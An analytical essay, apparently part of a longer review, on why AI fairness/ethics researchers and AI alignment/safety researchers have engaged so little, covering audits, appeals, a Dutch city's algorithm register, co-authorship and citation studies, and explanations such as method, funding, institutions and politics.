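Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. An organisation can be accountable to one party and not to another. The supplier of the hospital's assistant has to answer to the hospital, which can cancel the contract, but may owe the patient no explanation.

An audit checks a system against a standard. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite a distinction between internal and external audits. A company's employees or contractors carry out internal audits. External auditors have no formal association with the company and no privileged access to the system. ProPublica's investigation was close to an external audit.

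The audit of Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants, is harder to classify. Applicants complete tasks, and a model scores how closely they resemble the employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the source code and found that the system met the 80% standard. Pymetrics had paid the university team and set the audit's scope, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed all this and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or results. The company then advertised its product as "independently audited".

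Even a fully independent audit against the 80% standard would only describe groups. A rejected applicant wouldn't learn whether her own score was wrong, and the employer wouldn't have to review it. Audits give affected people power only if those people, or a regulator acting for them, can use a bad result to stop or change the system. Otherwise audits just provide information, which may still be valuable to a journalist or a lawyer.

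Documentation gives affected people little power. A datasheet records where a dataset came from, what it contains and which uses its makers recommend. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. A hospital might learn from a model card that an AI assistant makes more mistakes with patients who speak little English, and could refuse to buy it. The patients will probably never see the card, and couldn't enforce it if they did.

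Recourse and appeal deal with individual decisions. In machine learning research, recourse often means telling people what they could change to get a better result, for instance that a bank would approve their loan if they asked for £2,000 less. This is useful to the borrower but doesn't change the bank's rule. In an appeal, the borrower asks the bank to change its decision. This gives her some power, provided the reviewer is independent enough to overturn the decision and she can find out enough to argue her case.

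In *Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration*, Roewer-Despres and Berscheid (2020) complained that nothing in North America guaranteed affected people either close involvement in audits or recourse when a system wronged them. They had earlier designed an accountability scheme that would make it harder for developers and their clients to blame each other. The developer would file a document setting out its technical responsibilities, such as testing. Once a qualified third party had approved it, the client, such as a hospital, would file another describing how it would tell people about the system and hear their appeals.

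They then criticised their own scheme for letting people challenge a system only after somebody had started using it on them, and for giving them no chance to question whether an organisation should use AI at all. An appeal might correct the patient's record, but only after the eye clinic had read it.

### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

The Netherlands has good reason to care about appeals because a scandal over childcare benefits showed how little people could do about wrongful decisions. Several Dutch cities now publish registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues examined the register of one unnamed city. It listed 18 systems in use, including Avola, a program that applies the written rules on who can receive welfare benefits. Caseworkers consult Avola and make the final decision.

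The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two staff from municipal ombudsman's offices, which mediate disputes between residents and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. Six of the eight marked up a system map based mainly on the register, adding whatever they thought was missing. The researchers used these maps to work out how the safeguards might fail a claimant.

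Suppose Avola uses out-of-date information and wrongly finds someone ineligible. The caseworker may trust the program because it seems only to apply the law. If the claimant complains, the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. Unless someone compares complaints, nobody will notice that other people have had the same problem.

The claimant could turn to the ombudsman, whose investigations the city must cooperate with. But the ombudsman would need to know how Avola turns the law into rules, and the city's assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights mentioned "legal tests" without explaining them. A civil court would also want evidence. The register showed only that the city had carried out the assessment, not what it had found. The researchers obtained the document and learned that the city had no error rate for Avola. According to the assessment,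 errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

These scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But they show how an appeal can depend on documentation. The register informs people, while the complaints procedure, the ombudsman and the court can each act on a decision. A claimant who can't show that the program makes mistakes will struggle to use any of them.

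De Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers with ombudsmen, civil society organisations and journalists in mind, because few claimants have the time or expertise to use them. This is sensible, since an ombudsman can ask for documents that a claimant wouldn't know existed. The city would also have to collect the missing figures, which may be difficult because one employee's account suggested that it lacked the expertise or resources to carry out the assessment properly. Earlier research found that registers at least prompt organisations to take stock of their algorithms and the risks.

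### Criticism from inside the field

No benefit claimants took part in the Dutch study. The researchers chose people who already act on claimants' behalf. An ombudsman's employee pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map, and a claimant might have had more to say about that meeting.

Critics have long made a similar complaint about fairness research as a whole. Weinberg reviewed 58 critiques from 2015 to 2021 and found that the absence of participatory design and democratic deliberation was one of nine recurring themes. A survey of critiques can't show how often researchers left affected people out. Young and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a review of four years of papers at FAccT and a related conference, which found a strong tendency to discuss ethics in the abstract, without social context or specific harms.

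Young and colleagues blame this partly on money. FAccT's sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several charitable foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation. Nobody on the smaller executive committee came from a civil rights or activist organisation.

The Pymetrics paper is their main example because FAccT published it in 2021, when one of the paper's university authors sat on the conference's executive committee. Reviewers judged papers without knowing who had written them, and the conference did not yet require full disclosure of funding during review, so they may not have known that Pymetrics had paid for the audit.

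The audit paper had already described the work as independent and at arm's length from the company. Young and colleagues concede that another arrangement might have produced the same favourable result, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted an unfavourable one. They support this suspicion with evidence from medicine, where company-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor even when their methods are sound. This evidence is a good reason to worry about FAccT, but it doesn't show that sponsors changed any particular finding there. Young and colleagues also disclose a social relationship with the founder of one of Pymetrics' competitors.

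There is also a case for having companies at the conference, because their engineers make design choices that affect billions of people and can't act on research they never hear about. Industry money doesn't always buy agreement, either. Amazon co-sponsored the programme that funded Weinberg's survey, and the survey criticises that programme for taking AI's benefits for granted. FAccT itself published the attack by Young and colleagues, and in 2022 it introduced more detailed funding disclosures.

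Disclosure mainly helps readers decide how far to trust a paper, and it would have done little for the job applicants whom Pymetrics screened. Young and colleagues want FAccT to go further by paying activists and community organisers to explain what they would find useful in a conference, and by holding open debates in the main programme. They also warn that including people in the discussion is not enough if more powerful participants still dominate it.

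## How separate the communities are

Young and colleagues wanted FAccT to hear more from activists and community organisers. How much its researchers hear from the alignment community is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as engagement. A fairness researcher and an alignment researcher could write a paper together about the hospital's AI assistant. One could also cite the other's work without meeting her, or argue in print that she is worrying about the wrong problem. Each of these can happen without the others. Co-authors may leave their fields' disagreements out of the paper, and a hostile critic may examine the other side's views more closely than someone who cites them politely.

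The two largest counts compare AI safety with AI ethics, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment and the participatory traditions.

### Who writes with whom

To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller took 102,329 papers from their twelve conferences and kept the 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords (2,874 papers), pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords (2,959), and mixed if it matched both (609). They labelled authors the same way, using all of each person's papers, so a safety researcher who had written one ethics paper became mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

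The main measure was homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, calculated here as the share of ties that join two authors from the same field. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for ties involving a safety author and 68.2% for ties involving an ethics author. The overall figure is the highest because a tie between the fields counts in both fields' figures but only once in the total. If the same people had paired up at random, roughly half the ties would have been within a field.

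The homophily figures that suggest a deep divide do not account for mixed authors, who make up 51% (2,328 of 4,564) of those in Roytburg and Miller's table. The three percentages fit a network with only three kinds of tie. For every 100 ties between safety and ethics authors, about 277 join two safety authors and 214 join two ethics authors.

Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to one side, although they don't say so. If they had dropped the mixed authors, homophily would be 100%, not 83.1%, because by their definitions a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have a tie. Two people have a tie only if they wrote a paper together, and that paper counts towards both of their labels. If it is a safety paper, neither of them can be a pure ethics author. But if they did assign mixed authors to a side, the 83.1% can't mean, as they write, that four in five collaborations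 are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

The method also pushes homophily up. Suppose five people with varied interests write one safety paper. The paper moves all five towards the safety label and creates ten ties among them. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, and homophily fell significantly. But shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share, so it can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from that connection.

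If the keyword labels are sound, the 51% means that about half of the regular authors have worked on both subjects. Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, so many of the mixed authors probably wrote some papers on each side. If people with two papers had drawn both at random from the whole collection, 59% of them would be mixed, which is not much more than 51%. But the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher might be counted as mixed just for testing a method. In a trial, the keyword search had a false positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove the irrelevant papers, but the labels still came from the keywords. The homophily figure is based on the same labels, so it would be unreliable too if they are wrong.

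Another of their measures suggests a smaller gap. Using chains of at most five co-authorships, they could connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. They could connect 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers were slightly harder to connect to each other than to safety researchers. With chains of up to seven, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields was no longer statistically significant.

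### The people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract, the most quoted passage of their study, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table behind this claim is about authors, not papers. It shows that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking each safety author to each ethics author pass through the best-connected 5% of authors.

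Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the fields depends on a few individuals, which would make it fragile. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4%, and the best-connected 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains, compared with 58.0% before. These differences are statistically significant but small, so the concentration comes mostly from how researchers collaborate in general. In most networks of co-authors, a few prolific people connect everyone else, whatever the subject.

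The same applies to the test in which they removed the best-connected authors. After 100 removals, the share of chains through the original top 1% fell to zero, but this also happened with shuffled labels. The rise in homophily, from 83.1% to 90.7% after 400 removals, is better evidence that prolific people do more than their share of the work across fields.

Roytburg and Miller published the final version in July 2026, in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association covers both safety and ethics, but Roytburg and Miller noticed that its call for papers put the two in separate tracks.

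### Who mentions whom

Co-authorship can't show whether researchers read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller left citations out because they considered them a noisy sign of how researchers receive a work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closest to a citation count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 papers up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers were the complete proceedings since 2018 of FAccT and of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Safety has no comparable conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and individual researchers.

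A language model read each paper, in full where possible, and recorded whether the paper referred to the other field or its literature. It found no such reference in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. These figures don't fit the complaint that only one side ignores the other.

Most of these mentions were brief. About 34% of all safety papers and 21% of all ethics papers did little more than mention the other field. The measure also counts one passing reference the same as twenty citations, and it can't distinguish a safety researcher who has read about participatory design from one who has used a fairness benchmark.

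The safety sample is also very broad. It includes general machine learning research from large companies, such as a method for generating images faster. Nobody would expect that paper to discuss AI ethics, so including papers like it may make the safety community look more isolated than it is.

### Who argues with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had the language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's priorities and arguments. Using the other field's methods was not enough, so an ethics paper about RLHF would score 1 unless it also discussed what safety researchers think. The integration score measured how far the paper brought the two fields' concerns together. Classing each score as low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4) gives four modes of engagement.

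| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,368 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalised coexistence, a paper includes both fields' concerns but doesn't discuss where the fields disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example is a public deliberation exercise by Huang and colleagues on how a language model should behave. It combined methods from both fields but barely addressed safety researchers' main worries. Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements while looking for common ground. One such paper argued that dividing researchers into those concerned with near-term and long-term problems causes confusion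 and conflict. Radical confrontation is mainly an attempt to discredit the other side. One ethics paper called worries about losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns".

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores don't measure intentions. A researcher who works on fair rankings and has no reason to mention loss of control gets the same label as one who avoids the subject on purpose. Most research papers address one narrow problem, and without a similar count for another pair of neighbouring fields, nobody can tell whether 95.4% is unusual. The figure does show that researchers in the two fields rarely debate each other openly in their papers.

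Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side. Among papers that referred to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers were confrontational, while critical bridging was about equally common (4.8% and 5.4%, respectively). Ethics researchers were thus more willing to attack safety research in print, while safety researchers more often took up ethical concerns without arguing about them. This politer approach may not help the hospital patient much if an alignment paper lists privacy among its motivations and then ignores privacy research.

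These comparisons rest on few papers and on difficult judgements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if they were convinced. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures aren't an independent check because they had seen the model's arguments by then.

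They also checked only about 3% of the papers that the model classified as disengaged. If the model had misclassified just 2% of all the disengaged papers, the rare modes would gain about 67 papers, an increase of two-fifths, while the disengaged share would fall only from 95.4% to 93.5%. The finding that debate is rare is therefore much more reliable than the exact balance between confrontation and bridging, although a gap as wide as 26 papers to 6 would probably remain despite some errors.

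### Where the subjects meet

The two fields overlap most directly in value alignment. About 31% of both the critical bridging papers and the confrontational ones dealt with moral reasoning, which includes finding out what people value, compared with only 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, the safety technique behind RLHF, appeared in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational ones and 10% of disengaged ones.

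The bridging papers tend to apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should adopt. The confrontational papers criticize this approach, and some express doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target for a system. The hospital panel has a similar problem, because its clinicians and patients can't both get the policy they want. A fifth of the disengaged papers covered robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when someone attacks it or its data change, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did.

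The largest gap in methods is in participatory work with stakeholders, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost entirely absent from the safety papers. They classified 290 papers under participatory or community-driven design, a category they created for ethics, and 29 under the nearest safety category, finding out stakeholders' requirements. They assigned the categories themselves without an independent check, so the exact counts are uncertain, but only very large errors would close the gap.

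Among the few papers that cross between the fields, however, between 28% and 31% in each of the three rare modes discussed including more people in developing or governing AI. Safety researchers who take an interest in the other field therefore come across the idea of participation, but it hasn't spread far into other safety researchers' methods.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers year by year and found them growing more similar, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers rather than the reverse. Safety researchers may be reading more ethics, or they may have reached the same subjects independently once chatbots had hundreds of millions of users. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also raise the possibility that AI writing tools are making all scientific prose more alike.

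### What the counts leave out

The ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study all came from FAccT and AIES, so the study misses most of the two design traditions, as Roytburg and Miller's does. Both datasets could omit a researcher who spent twenty years presenting at CHI and the Participatory Design Conference, along with any alignment researcher who worked with her.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded blog posts, because they usually lack the publication details needed for this kind of analysis. This leaves out posts on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss much of their newest work. Christiano's definition of alignment first appeared as a blog post. The omission could bias the results in either direction, since forums may contain both careful discussions of participatory research and much ruder dismissals than would appear in conference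 papers.

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to filling the first gap. It reviews more than 400 papers from human-computer interaction, machine learning and language processing, published mainly between January 2019 and January 2024. Like the founders of value sensitive design, Shen and colleagues included people who don't use an AI system but may be affected by it. They found that many alignment papers aimed to serve humans in general without specifying which groups, and that researchers had done too little to audit AI for social values.

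The review shows that researchers in human-computer interaction were working on alignment by then, so the communities shared at least a subject. It can't show how separate they were, because Shen and colleagues chose papers for their relevance to alignment and sorted them by topic. They didn't count how often the machine learning papers cited the design papers, or check whether anyone had changed a method after reading one.

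Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, looked more closely at what alignment papers specify. From 37,260 abstracts in language-processing conferences and journals between 2022 and 2025, they selected 281 papers about socially desirable AI behaviour. Their annotators labelled what was being aligned in each paper, and the most common label was "underspecified". Many papers also did not define the population whose values were in question, and few gave a theoretical reason for their choices.

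Dönmez and Falenska measured how clearly papers described their aims, not what researchers had read, so their study doesn't show whether the field knows the design literature. Failing to name stakeholders suggests that it doesn't, since someone trained in value sensitive design would have begun by listing them. But a researcher may know that literature well and still write "human values" in an abstract because the dataset came from anonymous raters.

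A more direct measure would be to count how many papers and forum posts on learning from human feedback cite work on value sensitive design or participatory design, and how many papers at CHI and the Participatory Design Conference cite alignment research. None of these four studies did this. For now, claims that alignment researchers ignored the design traditions rest on individual works, and not all of these support them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, for example, acknowledged participatory design in 2021.

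## Why the communities engaged so little

Counts of papers and co-authors can show that the communities engaged little, but not why. Writers on both sides have offered five explanations: the communities worked on different problems, needed different kinds of results, disagreed about which harms mattered most, depended on different institutions, and distrusted each other's politics. A good explanation has to cover neglect in both directions, since most ethics papers didn't mention safety research either. It also has to explain why the communities ignored each other far more often than they argued.

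### Whose goal could wait

The most charitable explanation is that alignment researchers could leave the question of whose goal an AI system should pursue, and the literature on stakeholders, for later. This assumes that who chooses the goal makes little difference if nobody can reliably get a system to pursue it, and that researchers can solve that technical problem without first settling whose goal it should be.

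Christiano's 2018 definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, relies on this division of labour. He wrote that a broader definition would also be defensible but would include many problems he considered much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. The same division helps explain why fairness researchers neglected alignment work. COMPAS scores defendants but doesn't pursue goals, so a fairness researcher studying it in 2017 would have learned little from a paper on reward hacking.

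In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel rejected the second premise, arguing that the technical and moral parts of the problem are entangled because the way engineers build a system affects which values they can build into it. For example, a system that maximises a single score suits a morality of adding up benefits better than a morality of rights that nobody may trade away. RLHF supports his argument, because a developer who uses one reward function for all raters for purely technical reasons also adopts something close to the Borda rule.

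Some people on the alignment side had doubts too. One reader replied to Christiano that his definition excluded urgent problems from alignment, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* objects that the definition assumes the operator's intent is "known, clear, and uncontested". This is a little unfair to Christiano, because his aligned assistant may have to work out what its operator wants. The objection applies better to a company whose chatbot has millions of users with conflicting intentions. The essay suggests that such companies find a rough average of people's judgements easier to use than real disagreement, and that it also makes a better product.

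Safety researchers also had some choice about what their field included. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simple view that AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, someone who tests a hospital's software for racial bias is a safety researcher. The paper argues that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

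The division of labour made most sense before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when alignment researchers wrote mainly about systems that didn't exist yet. Once companies were using RLHF to shape what hundreds of millions of people read, they were already deciding whose goals their models would serve, whether or not anyone had studied the question.

### Local findings and general methods

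Participatory research usually produces knowledge about one setting, such as how a food charity in Pittsburgh wants to balance poverty against driving time. Alignment researchers wanted methods that would work for any objective and needed results they could turn into a training signal or a proof. They had no use for local findings that couldn't become either, even if the findings were good.

Even researchers who wanted to connect the fields have accepted parts of this argument. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues) states that context-specific goals such as fairness are difficult to formalise in a way that applies everywhere. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that participants at a Stanford meeting worried about researchers formalising concepts too early. Their example was intersectionality, the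 idea that a Black woman may face discrimination that neither Black men nor white women face. An engineer might reduce this to a separate error rate for each combination of race and sex without asking how the discrimination arises.

Local findings can lead to general ones. A dispute about risk scores in one Florida county led to Chouldechova's proof, which applies to any tool that labels people high or low risk. WeBuildAI turned the views of 23 people in Pittsburgh into trained models and a voting rule, which is close to what alignment researchers do with raters.

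Alignment research has even produced a formal argument for including more people. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered an agent who cares about several things but can measure only some of them. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a process that keeps optimising the measured things eventually leaves the agent arbitrarily badly off, because it sacrifices everything else to get more of them. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell offered a second reading of the result, in which each thing matters to a different person.

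Suppose a hospital's billing office, doctors and patients each get 10 units of benefit from its AI assistant, where 0 means no better off than without it, and the total can't exceed 30. If training rewards only the combined benefit to the billing office and doctors, the developer can raise that score from 20 to 30 by shifting the patients' 10 units to them. The score reaches 40 if the patients end up at −10, perhaps because the assistant's notes expose private details that support higher bills. The patients would then have been better off if the hospital had never bought the assistant.

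The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent, but a clear note can help both the doctor and the patient. Members of the audience pointed out that the conclusion may fail without this assumption. The argument also supports counting patients' interests more than it supports giving them a vote, since a designer could add privacy to the objective without consulting anyone. But the designer has to know what to add, and patients are more likely than the billing office to notice that privacy is missing.

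The difference in method explains the neglect of the design traditions fairly well, but it explains much less of the neglect of fairness research, which was highly mathematical and appeared at the same machine learning conferences as alignment work.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics believed the safety community's warnings that AI may cause human extinction took some of the limited attention, money and regulators' time away from people whom AI was already harming. They concluded that researchers who cared about present harms should resist such warnings and had little reason to cooperate with those who issued them.

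The argument spread widely in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes it, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". More recently, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) also support the argument in *AI going rogue?*. They want attention to shift from the worst conceivable outcomes to the structures in which people use AI.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the version of the argument found in the press. The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from real harms today.

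Swoboda and colleagues found the argument largely unsupported. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives already had influence because of their money. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues conceded some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might clean a model's training data first, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

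These examples show that present harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got otherwise. They also stop in 2024, before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though the cases they cite are easy to check.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three online experiments in 2024, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would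 be.

| Effect of reading the existential-risk headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the effects with an asterisk remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The best evidence of distraction was the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. People in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

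The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people forget about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and treats the results as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

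People can rate every risk as worrying, but a foundation that spends money on one risk has less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the agendas of institutions. Funding, at least, was still available in November 2023, when ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms and related public interests, though nobody knows how much they would have given without the talk of extinction.

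In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, a research institute, said that nonprofits concerned with the long-term future spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views these fellowships crowd out. Answering his question would require finding out what the congressional offices would have worked on without the fellows.

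The distraction argument could explain why researchers kept apart even if it is false, as long as ethics researchers believed it. But it would explain open opposition better than silence, and very few ethics papers openly attacked safety research.

### Separate money, forums and training

Researchers learn what to read from the people who train, fund and review them. The alignment community built much of its own training, funding and publishing outside universities, so a young alignment researcher could make a career without a reviewer ever asking about participatory design.

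*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of how this worked. It identifies four practices that hold the community together: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research itself, and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed explained at the Stanford workshop that the Alignment Forum partly takes the place of a journal, and that its moderators decide who counts as an expert. Forecasts help recruit people, especially when AI improves faster than people had predicted.

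Funding also attracted outsiders. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of them saw this as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. The exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community kept growing.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a more recent account of the AI safety community. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism more credible. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

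David Krueger, an AI professor who works on alignment, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Some also expected AI to match humans within a few years, which makes three months of peer review seem long. WeBuildAI took a year to design one algorithm, so researchers who expected AI to advance that quickly were unlikely to copy it.

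The most telling evidence comes from another neighbouring field, language processing. Transformer reports that some researchers there are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. They say the newcomers don't engage seriously with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Language processing is technical, formal and not especially political. If alignment researchers overlooked its literature too, their separate institutions can cause neglect even without differences in politics or method.

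There are good objections. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't show that alignment was unusually closed. Fairness researchers also have their own conference and sponsors. Funding didn't always keep the communities apart, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning. Some of the isolation began because other academics rejected alignment research. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics considered it "very fringe", and government funders still show little interest in it, so alignment researchers had reason to build their own institutions.

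Academic reviewers may also have kept some of the argument out of print. Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, also of Data & Society, edited a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, which included the paper by Ahmed and colleagues. They told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to publish, and that earlier reviewers had found them too negative about the community or objected to them explicitly discussing power. This is the editors' own account, and rejected authors often blame reviewers. If the editors are right, though, counts of published papers understate how much the ethics side had to say about safety.

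### Politics and the pause letter

One explanation is that the two communities distrusted each other. Some ethics researchers thought AI safety had grown out of a harmful ideology, and some people in the safety community thought ethics research was partisan or trivial. People tend not to cite or work with those they consider morally discredited.

Gebru and Torres made the harshest case against the safety community in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), also in *First Monday*. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a person can, has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.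 Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these circles working largely on AI safety, told Hendrix that the leading AI companies came directly out of them.

Someone who accepts Gebru and Torres's argument will see an alignment researcher as part of the problem, and will worry that working together makes the movement look respectable. But an idea's history doesn't determine whether it is true. A proof about reward models is valid or invalid whatever its author thinks about the far future. The argument also groups people who are racing to build AGI with people who want to stop them. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols, and many people who worry about losing control of AI could support that.

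The dispute over the 2023 pause letter followed a similar pattern. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Nine days later, the four replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm companies were already doing. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated media, but wanted regulation to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Both sides wanted governments to restrain the same few companies and disagreed mostly about why.

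People in and around the safety community explain the rift in different ways. In one online discussion among effective altruists, a participant thought the two fields attract people with different politics, who then find each other threatening. Another thought the hostility came mainly from the ethics side. A third disagreed, and said that safety people's posts gave the impression that fairness research was "somewhere between useless and negligibly positive". Krueger has warned that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident amateurs.

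Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, argue that the picture of two opposing camps is false and that repeating it could help to create them. *From paperclips to bombs*, a text analysis of online discussions in the safety community, supports part of this. It found a shift towards "tangible risks" after the release of ChatGPT, and most authors wrote about the full range of risks instead of splitting into factions. However, tangible risks can include terrorist bombs, so the shift does not show that the community became more interested in people such as welfare claimants.

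The best-known clashes between the communities date from 2023 and 2024, so they can't explain why so few papers crossed between the fields in 2018. They probably did make it harder for the communities to start engaging later.

### People who tried to connect the fields

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, made an early appeal for social scientists, mainly to run experiments. In one design, people would play two AI systems arguing about a question, and researchers would test whether a human judge picked the right answer. This gave social scientists a real job in alignment, but the job was to study how reliably people judge, not who should judge. Askell later became the first-named author of *Claude's Constitution*, which does deal with whom an AI system should serve.

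*The Challenge of Value Alignment*, which Gabriel wrote with Vafa Ghazavi in 2021, went further by treating older work on technology and values as part of the same subject. It also argued that the power and autonomy of AI systems raise problems that the older work did not address. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks value sensitive design had already solved alignment, because that work dealt with tools such as cookie managers, which don't make their own plans.

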